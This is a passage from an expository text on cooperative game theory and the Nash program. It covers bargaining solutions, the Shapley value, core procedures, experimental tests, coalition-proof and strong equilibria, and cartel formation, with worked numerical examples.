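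Binmore is right about what Gauthier's argument proves. The table of conditional rules describes a larger game than the contribution game, which occupies only its four lower right cells, and the equilibrium in which both players contribute exists only because of the added row and column. Gauthier could reply that people really do play the larger game, since they choose friends and business partners partly by character. Whether they do depends on how well they can read each other and whether they keep to a disposition when the time comes to act. The second is harder to establish without an enforcer. A player whom others take for a constrained maximiser gets 2 by contributing and 4 by holding back, so the most profitable disposition would be to appear constrained without being so.

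## Can bargaining among self-interested players yield the cooperative division?

Conditional commitments can support any division that gives each player at least their minimax payoff, so players who can make such commitments still have to settle on a division. Cooperative theory often selects a single division, but an equilibrium can reach the joint optimum and still divide the payoff differently, as in the following game.

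| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks top** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks bottom** | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |

Top-left is an equilibrium, because player 1 would get 3 instead of 4 by switching alone and player 2 would get 0 instead of 1. Its total of 5 is the largest in the table. The minimax payoffs are 1 for player 1 and −1 for player 2, so the division (4, 1) is also in the core. But the Shapley value is (3.5, 1.5), and Nash's theory of bargaining gives the same division.

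### Threats and side payments

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended an earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which the players can threaten each other. Each player first commits to what they will do if the talks fail, and the two then negotiate a binding agreement. If they can make side payments, they agree on the outcome with the highest total payoff and split equally the gain over what they would get by carrying out their threats.

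Suppose the threats would give the players *t*₁ and *t*₂. Player 1 then ends up with *t*₁ + (5 − *t*₁ − *t*₂)/2 = (5 + *t*₁ − *t*₂)/2. Player 1 therefore wants threats that make the difference *t*₁ − *t*₂ as large as possible, and player 2 wants to make it as small as possible. The difference is 3 or 0 in the top row and 6 or 2 in the bottom row. Player 1 does best by threatening bottom whatever player 2 threatens, and player 2 does best by threatening right. These threats would lead to (1, −1), with a total of 0. The players gain 5 by agreeing, so each gets 2.5 more, for payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. They play top-left, and player 1 makes a side payment of 0.5 to player 2.

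Player 1 pays for something that player 2 might have done anyway, because player 1 would lose more if bargaining broke down. Compared with top-left, player 1 would lose 3 and player 2 would lose 2, and the payment is half the difference.

A self-interested player 1 has reason to pay only if they expect player 2 to carry out the threat. In this game, bottom-right is also an equilibrium, so each player has reason to carry out their threat if they expect the other to do so. In other games, a player's best threat can be an action they would rather not carry out. Suppose player 1 can only pick top. Player 2's best threat is still to go right, which would lower player 1's payoff by 4 and player 2's by only 1. Nash's solution is then (2.5, 2.5), with a payment of 1.5. But if player 1 refused to pay, player 2 would do better by going left. Nash's theory gives player 2 the 2.5 only because it assumes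 that players can commit to their threats.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same division by splitting a game into two simpler ones whose payoffs sum to the original's. In the first, both players receive the average of their two payoffs in each cell, so they have identical interests. In the second, player 1 receives half the difference between the payoffs and player 2 loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. Each player's *cooperative-competitive value*, or coco value, is the highest payoff in the shared-interest game plus that player's minimax payoff in the zero-sum game. In this example, the highest shared payoff is 2.5, at top-left. In the zero-sum game, player 1 receives 1.5 or 0 in the top row and 3 or 1 in the bottom row, so the minimax payoffs are 1 for player 1 and −1 for player 2. The coco value is therefore (3.5, 1.5).

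Their own example has two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. The beach has 200 customers a day and the airport has 80. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach wherever the other goes, so in equilibrium they earn $300 and $100. If vendor 2 moved to the airport, they would earn $600 and $80. The coco value is $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2. To reach it, vendor 2 moves to the airport and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160, so each earns $140 more than in equilibrium.

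Kalai and Kalai show that with two players and side payments, all the major theories of bargaining and arbitration agree on this value. They also prove that it is the only rule that satisfies five conditions, one of which is that an additional strategy never lowers a player's value. In the game above, having bottom as an option raises player 1's value from 2.5 to 3.5, although the players never use it. In non-cooperative play, the same option can hurt player 1. Without it, player 1 gets 4 in the only equilibrium, but adding it means the players might end up in the equilibrium where player 1 gets 1.

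*Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010) notes that zero-sum games with more than two players have no simple minimax value, which makes the coco value harder to define for larger groups. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give a formula for a value that applies to any number of players and equals Kalai and Kalai's coco value when there are two.

### Nash's axioms

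The equal split of the gain comes from Nash's earlier theory. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, idealised the two bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. They can reach any of a range of agreements, including lotteries, and get the disagreement payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂ if they fail. Earlier economists had thought the result indeterminate, since many agreements are efficient and better for both than no deal. Nash instead listed properties that a solution should have:

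- *Efficiency*: the agreement is Pareto efficient.
- *Symmetry*: if the players' positions are interchangeable, they get the same payoff.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the units or the zero point of a player's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some of the agreements that the players did not choose become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

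Only one rule has all four properties. It selects the agreement that maximises the product (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' payoffs.

To see why, rescale the payoffs so that disagreement gives each player 0 and the agreement with the largest product gives each player 1. No available agreement can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2. If one did, the players could mix a small chance of it with the agreement at (1, 1) and get a product above 1. Now consider a larger problem in which every pair of non-negative payoffs with a sum of at most 2 is available. By symmetry and efficiency, its solution is (1, 1). Removing the extra agreements doesn't change the choice, so (1, 1) also solves the rescaled problem. By scale invariance, the agreement with the largest product therefore solves the original problem.

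When both players value money one for one, the product is largest when they split the gain equally, which is the rule used above. Maximizing the product can give an unequal split when they value money differently. Suppose they divide a dollar. Player 1's utility equals their share, while player 2's is the square root of theirs, which makes player 2 risk-averse. The product is then largest when player 1 gets two thirds and player 2 gets one third.

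### A demand game

Nash also wanted to derive the same solution by treating the steps of a negotiation as moves in a non-cooperative game. The search for procedures whose equilibria produce cooperative solutions is now called the *Nash program*. Nash argued that when rational bargaining and a list of reasonable principles lead to the same division, each approach supports the other.

Nash's procedure was a *demand game*. Each player demands a share of a dollar without seeing the other's demand. If the demands sum to at most a dollar, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. This game has too many equilibria to predict how the players will divide the dollar. Any pair of demands that adds up to a dollar, such as 90 cents and 10 cents, is an equilibrium, because a player who asks for less gets less and a player who asks for more gets nothing. Both players demanding the whole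 dollar is also an equilibrium, since neither can get anything by asking for less.

To choose among these equilibria, Nash supposed that the players are slightly unsure how much money there is. Asking for more then raises a player's payoff if they agree, but makes it less likely that the two demands will be compatible. Suppose each extra cent demanded reduces the chance of agreement by 2% of its current level when the demands add up to about the expected total. An extra cent would add only 1.7% to the payoff of a player demanding 60 cents, who should therefore ask for less, but 2.5% to that of a player demanding 40 cents, who should ask for more. Both are content only if they demand equal amounts, here 50 cents each.

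With other utilities, each player weighs the percentage gain in utility from demanding slightly more against the percentage loss in the chance of agreement. That loss is the same for both players, so in equilibrium a small increase in their own share must raise each player's utility by the same percentage. This condition also maximizes the product of their utilities. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the equilibrium payoffs approach Nash's solution.

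### Taking turns to make offers

Players in the demand game make only one demand each. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, they take turns making offers. Player 1 proposes a division of the dollar, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes a counteroffer in the next round, and the players continue taking turns until one accepts. Both players discount their payoffs by a factor δ for each round of delay.

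This game has many Nash equilibria, including some in which a player threatens to refuse anything below 90 cents, but only one subgame-perfect outcome. Let *M* be the most that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and *m* the least. A player who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer, so refusing is worth between δ*m* and δ*M* today. The proposer can keep at least 1 − δ*M*, because the other player will accept anything above δ*M*, and can't keep more than 1 − δ*m*. So *m* ≥ 1 − δ*M* and *M* ≤ 1 − δ*m*. Subtracting these gives *M* − *m* ≤ δ(*M* − *m*), which is possible only if *M* and *m* are equal. Then *M* = 1 − δ*M*, and the proposer's share is

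*M* = 1/(1 + δ).

The other player gets δ/(1 + δ) and accepts immediately, so no money is lost to delay. If δ is 0.5, the first proposer gets two thirds of the dollar. If δ is 0.9, that share falls to about 53%, and as δ approaches 1 it approaches one half, which is Nash's solution.

Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the limit is Nash's solution for other utilities as well. Serrano explains why. Let *A* be the equilibrium division when player 1 proposes and *B* the division when player 2 proposes. Each player is just willing to accept the other's offer, so player 2's utility from *A* is δ times their utility from *B*, and player 1's utility from *B* is δ times their utility from *A*. The product of the two players' utilities is therefore the same in *A* and *B*. As δ approaches 1, *A* and *B* converge, and two efficient divisions with the same product can converge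 only to the division that maximizes it, which is Nash's solution. If δ is 0.9, for example, the risk-averse player 2 from above gets about 30 cents when player 1 proposes and 37 cents when player 2 does. Both amounts approach a third of a dollar as δ approaches 1.

The limit is an equal split only if the players have the same utility function and are equally patient. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a dollar by 1% for player 1 and 2% for player 2. By the same reasoning, player 1 gets 0.02/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 67 cents, as the first proposer. This advantage doesn't disappear if they exchange offers more quickly, because it depends on the ratio of their losses from delay. Nash's assumption that the bargainers are equally skilled rules out such differences.

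As in repeated games, δ can also stand for the chance of another round. In the game at the start of this section, suppose the players expect to play bottom-right and get (1, −1) if talks break down. They then bargain over a gain of 5, and the proposer gets 5/(1 + δ) of it. As the risk of breakdown shrinks, the payoffs approach 3.5 and 1.5, so bargaining leads to Nash's division here without either player committing to a threat. But if the players expect to play top-left after a breakdown, they have nothing to bargain over, and they get 4 and 1. Player 2's extra 0.5 therefore depends on which equilibrium the players expect after a breakdown.

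### A procedure for the Shapley value

Rubinstein's result doesn't extend directly to three players who must all agree, because they can sustain many different divisions by rewarding and punishing one another for how they respond to offers. Vijay Krishna and Serrano restored a single prediction by letting a player who accepts an offer take their share and leave while the others go on bargaining with the proposer, so nobody can punish a player for accepting.

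Groups within the whole often have bargaining power of their own, which the Shapley value reflects. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell devised a procedure in 1996 that yields this value. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. A random draw selects one of the remaining players to propose a division of what they can produce together.
2. The others respond in turn. If all of them accept, they carry out the proposal.
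3. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with whatever they can produce alone, and the rest start again.

In an example from Serrano's survey, three players can produce 60 together. Player 1 can produce 54 with either of the others, and no other coalition can produce anything. If only players 1 and 2 remain, whoever proposes keeps all 54, because the other would get nothing by refusing. Each is equally likely to propose, so each expects 27. Players 1 and 3 would also expect 27 each if only they remained, while players 2 and 3 would get nothing without player 1.

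In the first round, if player 1 proposes, the others expect nothing from refusing, so player 1 keeps all 60. If player 2 proposes, players 1 and 3 expect 27 each from refusing, so player 2 has to offer them that much and keeps 6. Similarly, player 3 keeps 6 when proposing. The three possible divisions are (60, 0, 0), (27, 6, 27) and (27, 27, 6), and their average is (38, 11, 11), the Shapley value.

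This works because a proposer can keep exactly what they add to the rest of the group, while each of the others gets what they would expect from bargaining without the proposer. Each player is equally likely to be the proposer, just as each is equally likely to join last in the calculation of the Shapley value. Repeating the argument for smaller groups gives the Shapley value in any game where adding members never reduces what a coalition can produce.

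The players get the Shapley value only on average, and the actual division depends heavily on who is drawn to propose. A variant reduces this dependence by letting a rejected proposer stay in the bargaining with probability ρ. If players' strategies depend only on who is still bargaining and the current offer, the average is still the Shapley value. If only the whole group can produce anything, the payoffs approach Nash's cooperative bargaining solution as ρ approaches 1.

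### A procedure for the core

The division (38, 11, 11) is not in the core, because players 1 and 2 get 49 between them but could produce 54 on their own. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, they can make a deal without player 3 only after player 3 has made a proposal and someone has refused it.

In 2010, Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel studied a procedure that gives coalitions this freedom. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a coalition and a division of what it can produce. If all its members accept, the coalition forms and the bargaining ends. Otherwise, a new round begins after a delay.

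If all three players in the example always had to agree, this procedure would give them 20 each on average. But players 2 and 3 each add only 6 to what the other two can produce, so player 1 would rather leave either of them out than give that player more than 6. As the players become more patient, their shares therefore approach (48, 6, 6), and the chance that they leave someone out approaches zero. Of all the divisions in the core, this one has the largest product of payoffs.

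Serrano reports in the later survey that Compte and Jehiel found that efficient equilibria of this procedure generally lead to that point when strategies are stationary and players are very patient. But such equilibria don't always exist, because players may settle for smaller coalitions. Other procedures remove the advantage of proposing first, for example by having an outsider make the proposals, and can therefore produce any division in the core rather than just one.

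### Would players join in the order the formula assumes?

The random joining order behind the Shapley value also suggests paying each player what they add on arrival. In *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, Lim (2026) asks whether players would accept their places in that order. In Lim's model, everyone has to join eventually, but a player whose turn comes early can let someone else go first.

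In the contribution game, the first player to join would receive 0 and the second would receive 4. Neither would want to go first, although the average payment of 2 each is the Shapley value and is in the core. A game is *convex* if a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. Lim proves that this problem occurs in every convex game except those where each player adds the same amount to every coalition. In convex games, the greater productivity of larger coalitions ensures that the Shapley value is in the core, but it also gives players a reason to wait.

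The solution is to pay early members again when others join. In the contribution game, the second player to join could keep 2 of the 4 and give the other 2 to the first. Each player then gets 2 whether they join first or second, so neither has a reason to wait. Lim shows that a similar scheme can produce any efficient division, as long as some payments can be negative.

When payments are more tightly restricted, making players willing to join can change the final division. In the earlier three-glove example, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the player who owns the scarce glove. If existing members must share equally whatever a newcomer doesn't receive, the voluntary scheme closest to the original payments gives that player 7/12. If payments also can't be negative, the share falls to 12/23, or about 52%.

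Lim's result challenges the familiar story about the Shapley value, in which players are paid as they join, more than it challenges Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, in which players negotiate a division of the whole amount at once. But Lim's result does show that a division can be stable once everyone has joined even when paying players as they join gives them a reason to hold out.

### Testing the procedures

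*An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) compared Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure with Eyal Winter's in the laboratory. In Winter's procedure, players take turns to state how much they want for joining a coalition, and a coalition forms when it can meet its members' demands. In theory, all the players should reach an agreement under either procedure, and their average payoffs should equal the Shapley value. Eighty students at Osaka University used Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, and 96 used Winter's. Each student played four four-player games twice, with new groups and roles every time.

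The full coalition formed in 61.9% of cases under Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure and 40.1% under Winter's. In a game where one player added nothing, these figures also count agreements among the other three as full coalitions. Smaller coalitions still produced something, so the players obtained about 86% and 78% of the possible total, respectively.

When the full coalition did form, Winter's procedure came closer to the Shapley value. In one game, the players had 200 to divide, with these average results:

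| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapley value** | 22.1 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 71.3 |
| **Winter** | 21.0 | 52.7 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| **Hart and Mas-Colell** | 45.5 | 48.7 | 50.5 | 55.3 |

Under Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, proposers offered close to an equal split. In the game where one player added nothing to any coalition, that player still received an average of 13 out of 100, probably because proposers feared a refusal. Under Winter's procedure, the other players used their option to leave that player out.

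The same team tested a procedure by David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein in which players bid for the right to propose. In theory, this also leads to the Shapley value, but in the tests it was less efficient than choosing the proposer at random and produced divisions further from the Shapley value. Winning bidders tended to propose divisions that favoured themselves, which made refusals more likely.

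In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) then let 344 students bargain more freely over the same four games. For at least five minutes, players could make, change and withdraw offers or demands whenever they liked, and some groups could also chat. The full coalition formed significantly more often than under the formal procedures. Groups made about three to eight offers or demands on average, while the formal procedures allowed at most four, so free bargaining gave them more chances to recover from a bad proposal. Results were similar whether players stated offers or demands.

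These results support the idea that self-interested people can often bargain their way to a large share of the joint gain. They give much less support to the precise divisions the theory predicts, because the players' payoffs depended on procedural differences that should not have mattered.

### Can a procedure justify any division?

James Bergin and John Duggan made precise an objection that had long circulated among researchers in the Nash program. An analyst who wants to obtain a particular solution can use a trivial procedure in which the players get a division that the solution recommends if they all agree to it, and all get something bad otherwise. This works for any solution, so we learn nothing about a solution's merits from the fact that some procedure leads to it.

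Serrano accepts this point but thinks a good procedure should also show what kind of negotiation leads to a solution, and should work for many games without the designer having to know the players' payoffs. The trivial procedure fails both tests, because an umpire would have to calculate the recommended division before checking whether the players had agreed to it. In the demand game over a dollar, an umpire needs to check only that the demands add up to no more than a dollar. Serrano also argues that analysts can often restate a procedure in terms of physical outcomes, such as shares of money or goods, so that its rules don't depend on the characteristic function.

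Nash also required that each participant should still be able to "utilize all the essential strength of his position." The trivial procedure fails this standard too. In the three-player example, an umpire could insist on 20 each and leave everyone with nothing if player 1 refused, although player 1 could produce 54 with just one partner. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure can be criticized by the same standard, because it prevents player 1 from using that partnership immediately. A defender of the core has good reason to consider the ability to do so part of player 1's essential strength.

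It is also awkward that small changes to the rules lead to different divisions. In another of Serrano's procedures, player 1 makes the offers and renegotiates separately with anyone who refuses. The two of them pool their proposed shares and divide equally whatever part both can claim. Players 2 and 3 can each claim at most 6, so each gets 3. The resulting division is the *nucleolus*, which makes the coalition that gains least from the agreement gain as much as possible, then the next coalition, and so on. The same 60 can therefore end up divided in at least four ways:

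| Procedure | Shares of players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell: a rejected proposer leaves | 38, 11, 11 on average |
| Compte and Jehiel: the proposer chooses a coalition | 48, 6, 6 in the limit |
| Serrano: player 1 renegotiates with anyone who refuses | 54, 3, 3 |
| Miyakawa: a variant of Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure | 20, 20, 20 |

*Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (2026) analyses two similar price-based procedures. When randomised, one gives the Shapley value on average. The other gives each player what they could get alone plus an equal share of the rest, which in this example would again be 20 each.

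Two-player bargaining has the same problem. In a procedure by Hervé Moulin, players bid for the right to make the first proposal. A player who refuses that proposal gets to make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability equal to the winning bid. This leads to the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, in which both players get the same fraction of the most they could hope for. The risk-averse player who gets 33 cents of a dollar under Nash's solution gets 38 here. Rubinstein's players compare offers close to the final agreement, while Moulin's compare the agreement with the extreme case where one of them takes everything.

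Serrano regards these differences as the main lesson of the program. They show which features of a negotiation favour which division. The Shapley value tends to appear when proposers are chosen at random and players who leave take their resources with them. The nucleolus tends to appear when a rejected offer becomes the starting point for further talks. Serrano is reluctant to call a procedure the "foundation" of a solution, because a game tree is seldom robust enough, and would reserve the word for the axioms.

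This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it weakens the claim that bargaining yields *the* cooperative division. Self-interested bargainers can reach many cooperative divisions, and which one depends on rules that somebody has to choose. The claim is strongest for two equally patient players who take turns making offers and know each other's preferences; without that knowledge, they may fail to agree at all. Nash's solution is also the limit of several quite different procedures, so it is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

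### Who enforces the bargain?

All these procedures assume that an accepted offer is final. Nash acknowledged this, writing that the theory needs "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments." The umpire has to enforce the agreement and, in the theory with threats, the threats too. Critics can therefore object that the Nash program doesn't derive cooperation from self-interest alone, because it assumes the binding agreements that separate cooperative from non-cooperative players.

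Serrano replies that non-cooperative theory needs an enforcer too, as in the dispute over how to define the two branches. The players can also design the procedure themselves, so it doesn't require a planner with aims of its own. In the later survey, Serrano mentions Vicente Salas-Fumás's criticism that the program takes too little account of the costs of carrying out its solutions.

The reply successfully defends the program's purpose, which is to explain how players divide a gain they can secure by agreement, but it doesn't show that they can do without the umpire. Two players in the contribution game could take turns making offers and quickly agree that both will contribute, for a payoff of 2 each. If nothing enforced the agreement and they never met again, each would still gain 2 by not contributing.

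## What changes when groups of players can act together?

With two players, the only possible group is the pair. With three or more, some players can make a deal that leaves the others out. An agreement that everyone prefers to no agreement may then break down because two of its members can do better together without the rest. A Nash equilibrium can still be open to this kind of breakdown, because its definition requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone.

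### Agreements that no group would break

In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed a stricter requirement, which is the fourth test of whether an equilibrium reaches the cooperative outcome. In a *strong equilibrium*, no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay the same. This applies to every coalition, from single players to the whole group, so a strong equilibrium is always a Nash equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for all the players. Both players contributing to the joint project is an example.

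The contribution game has no strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by leaving its only Nash equilibrium together. But without a court to enforce it, that joint deviation wouldn't last, because each player would then do better by not contributing. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) uses a prisoner's dilemma of this kind to argue that Aumann's requirement is too strong, because an agreement shouldn't have to withstand a deviation that the deviating players wouldn't stick to.

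Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed the *coalition-proof equilibrium*, in which no coalition has a stable deviation that benefits all its members. Any deviation by a single player is stable. A deviation by a pair is stable if neither member would then gain by changing strategy alone. A deviation by a larger group is stable if no smaller group within it would then have a further stable deviation that benefits all its members. In the contribution game, the joint switch to contributing isn't stable, so the outcome in which nobody contributes is coalition-proof, although it isn't a strong equilibrium.

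Ray and Vohra (1997) point out in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* that the coalition-proof equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria that no other Nash equilibrium improves on. In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag meets this definition, but both hunting hare does not. The definition therefore assumes that players who can talk will reach the better equilibrium, an assumption that stag hunt experiments only partly support.

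Talking does much less for players who have a strong reason to free-ride. Moreno and Wooders prove that if repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves only one outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof. So in a public-goods problem with any number of people, where each person always does best by not contributing, letting them meet and form groups changes nothing unless they can also enforce their agreements.

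Strong equilibria are also rare because, as Dubey proved, they use only pure strategies in almost all finite games. If two or more players randomise, they are in an equilibrium of the smaller game formed by holding everyone else's strategies fixed. An equilibrium in which nobody uses a pure strategy is almost always inefficient for its players, so they could gain by changing together. If only one player randomises, that player must be indifferent between two actions, and almost any small change in payoffs would remove the tie. A typical game whose only equilibria involve randomising therefore has no strong equilibrium.

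Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium either. In an example by Moreno and Wooders, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, player 3 pays 1 to each of the others. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 each pay 1 to player 3. In one kind of Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose the same side and player 3 chooses the opposite one, but players 1 and 2 could win by both switching. In the only other equilibrium, everyone tosses a coin. Players 1 and 2 then lose 1/2 each on average, but they could break even on average by both choosing heads.

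The problem disappears if players 1 and 2 can both follow a single coin toss that player 3 doesn't see. If player 3 also picks a side at random, everyone's average payoff is 0, and no player or group can gain by deviating. Stability therefore depends on whether a group can coordinate its random choices as well as its deliberate ones.

When strong equilibria exist, they can be less wasteful than other equilibria. *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation* (Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand, 2025) studies players who build a network in which both ends of a link must agree to it. Each player's cost is α times the total length of their links, plus their total distance from everyone else. Suppose a direct link is never longer than a detour, and α is no larger than the number of players. If the only possible changes are a single player cutting links or a pair adding one, the total cost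 of the worst stable network is up to about α times the optimum. If any group can rearrange its links, this ratio grows only in proportion to √α.

With arbitrary lengths, however, the ratio can reach α + 1 even if every group can deviate. A group changes its links only if all its members gain, so changes that would lower the total cost may not happen. In an older version of the game, one player can create a link alone and all links have the same length. Strong equilibria in that version cost at most 1.5 times the optimum when a link costs 2 or more, but none exist when a link costs between 1 and 2.

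### Majority rule and the empty core

Cooperative theory has the same difficulty. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) describes the core as the outcomes "from which there is no tendency to move away." There are no such outcomes when the three players divide one unit by majority vote.

Suppose players 1 and 2 agree to take half each. Player 3, who would get nothing, can offer player 2 two thirds and keep one third. Player 1 can then offer player 3 half, which would leave player 2 with nothing and so give player 2 a reason to make the next offer. In any division, at least one player has a positive share, which the other two can take and divide between themselves.

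In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the exact condition for the core to be non-empty. In their condition, players divide their time among coalitions, and a coalition that operates half the time produces half its worth. The core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable produces more than the whole group could by working together full time. The "only if" part holds because a core division gives the members of every coalition at least what they could produce by themselves, so no timetable can produce more than the sum of everyone's shares. Under majority rule, each of the three pairs can operate half the time, which produces 1.5, while the whole group can produce only 1, so the core is empty. If each pair could secure only 2/3, the timetable would produce exactly 1, and the equal split would be in the core.

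Coalition-proofness can reject an agreement because of a deviation that an outsider could break up. Suppose three players each write down a way to divide a sum, and a division takes effect if at least two of them choose it. If all three write down half each for players 1 and 2, then players 2 and 3 can gain by switching to two thirds for player 2 and one third for player 3. Neither would gain by abandoning the new deal on their own, so it counts as a stable deviation. Player 1 could end it at once by offering player 3 half, but the definition ignores this because it allows only members of the deviating group to deviate again. It is debatable whether such a short-lived deal should be enough to upset an agreement.

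### What is a coalition worth?

Under majority rule, any two of the three players can secure a payoff of 1 whatever the third does. But in most situations, a coalition's payoff depends on what the players outside it do, so defining a characteristic function requires an assumption about their behavior.

Traditional measures of what a coalition can achieve assume that outsiders do it as much harm as they can. The α measure is what the coalition can guarantee if it chooses its strategy first, and the β measure is what it can get if the outsiders choose first and it can reply. In matching pennies without randomising, for example, the player who wants the coins to match can guarantee only −1 by the α measure but gets 1 by the β measure.

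This pessimism comes from zero-sum games, which von Neumann and Morgenstern studied first. In such a game, outsiders gain whatever a coalition loses, so they benefit from hurting it. In other games, they may have to hurt themselves to hurt the coalition. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, find it extraordinary that theorists assumed for so long that outsiders would hurt the coalition anyway, and ask why it should expect others to act against it "without regard to their own interests."

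The alternative is to treat each coalition as a single player and find the Nash equilibrium of the game between coalitions. This requires an assumption about how the players outside a coalition group themselves. One convention, the γ measure, assumes that these outsiders all act separately. A partition function needs no such assumption because it lists a coalition's worth under every possible grouping of the outsiders. Chan proves that any partition function in which coalitions always gain by merging describes the equilibria of some strategic game. A merger can therefore help or harm outsiders by any amount.

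The β measure does have a natural use in repeated games. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, recalls the 1959 paper's main theorem, that the average payoffs in strong equilibria of an endlessly repeated game correspond to the "acceptable" payoffs of a single round. Game theorists now call this set of acceptable payoffs the *β-core*. It contains the feasible payoffs that no coalition can be sure of improving on. For each coalition, the outsiders have a joint strategy that prevents it from making all its members better off, however it replies.

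If the payoffs are in the β-core, then for any coalition, the players outside it have a strategy that prevents it from gaining. They can threaten to use that strategy forever if the coalition deviates, so no coalition gains in the long run. If the payoffs aren't in the β-core, some coalition has a profitable reply to anything the outsiders might do. It can use the right reply in every round, so the original plan isn't a strong equilibrium.

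Without side payments, the β-core of the contribution game consists of the efficient payoffs that give neither player less than 0, from (0, 10/3) through (2, 2) to (10/3, 0). The folk theorem for individual deviations also allows inefficient average payoffs such as (1, 1). Aumann's theorem excludes these because the two players could both gain by deviating together. Every strong equilibrium of the repeated contribution game is therefore efficient, though only (2, 2) is the joint optimum.

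With three or more players, there may be no strong equilibrium. If three players split one unit by majority vote in every round, the β-core is empty, since two players can always exclude the third. The theorem also doesn't require the outsiders' threats to be credible, so outsiders might have to harm themselves forever to keep a coalition's payoff down. Ray and Vohra raise the same objection.

### A cartel of three firms

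Ray and Vohra use a market to show how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the earlier market, where the price is 1 minus the total quantity sold, has three identical firms with no costs. If *m* independent sellers compete, each earns 1/(*m* + 1)², so three separate firms earn 1/16 each. A cartel of all three earns the monopoly profit of 1/4, or 1/12 each if they share it equally.

Suppose one firm leaves. If the other two stay together, the market has two sellers, and the firm that left earns 1/9, which is more than the 1/12 it earned in the cartel. But the remaining pair also earns 1/9, or 1/18 each. They would earn 1/16 each if they split up, so they split. The firm that left then also earns 1/16, which is less than 1/12. A firm that foresees this will stay in the cartel.

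| What a firm expects if it leaves | What it would earn | Which divisions of 1/4 are stable |
|---|---|---|
| The others flood the market | 0 | Any in which no share is negative |
| The others split up | 1/16 | Any that give each firm at least 1/16 |
| The others stay together | 1/9 | None |

The first row, the pessimistic measure, implies that a firm should accept almost no profit, because the other two could drive the price to zero. Ray and Vohra call this absurd, since flooding the market would also wipe out the other two firms' profits. The last row makes the cartel impossible, because the three firms would need 1/9 each, or 1/3 in total, which is more than the cartel earns. Only the middle row follows from what the remaining firms would want to do.

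In larger industries, the remaining firms may want to stay together. If *s* firms form a cartel and *k* firms stay outside it, there are *k* + 1 sellers, and each cartel member earns 1/(*s*(*k* + 2)²). If the cartel broke up completely, each member would earn 1/(*s* + *k* + 1)². The members do at least as well together when *s* is at least (*k* + 1)².

With one firm outside, a cartel therefore needs four members to hold together. In an industry of four firms, no firm leaves the full cartel, because the cartel would collapse with only three members. In an industry of five, if one firm leaves the cartel, the other four have no reason to split. The firm that left earns 1/9 and the other four earn 1/36 each, although a full cartel would have given each of the five 1/20.

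Ray and Vohra prove that when firms bargain over which cartels to form, a full cartel forms only if there are at most four firms. Larger industries have one cartel and some outsiders. With 5 to 10 firms, one stays out and the industry earns 89% of the monopoly profit. With 11 to 18, two stay out and the industry earns 75%. The cartel's customers benefit, but the firms fail to reach their joint optimum.

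The number of firms at which the full cartel is stable depends on the rules. In Ray and Vohra's 1997 model, coalitions can break up but can't merge again. There too, the full cartel is stable with up to four firms and unstable with five to eight, but it can be stable again with nine.

### Staying out of the agreement

Outsiders can gain even more when the agreement provides a public good. In another example from the 1999 paper, three people get 1 each if they all cooperate. If one leaves, the other two keep cooperating because they get 0.25 each that way and nothing if they split up. The leaver gets 2 from what they provide. Each of the three would therefore need at least 2 to stay, or 6 in total, but the group produces only 3, so one leaves and the total falls to 2.5.

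Nobody in this example has private information, and a court would enforce any contract the three signed, so Coase's argument suggests they should reach an efficient agreement. But the 1997 paper proves that some games with three or more players have no stable agreement that is efficient, even if the payoffs change slightly. Two players avoid this problem if they know which equilibrium would follow a breakdown, because whoever walks away leaves only one player behind and so can't benefit from continued cooperation among the rest.

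Ray and Vohra also work out how the result depends on the number of people. Suppose *y* units of a public good cost *y* to produce and are worth √*y* to each person. A group of *s* people does best for itself by producing *s*²/4 units. Each member then gains *s*/4 after splitting the cost equally, while anyone outside the group gains *s*/2 for free. Smaller groups contribute nothing, because the largest one already produces more than they would.

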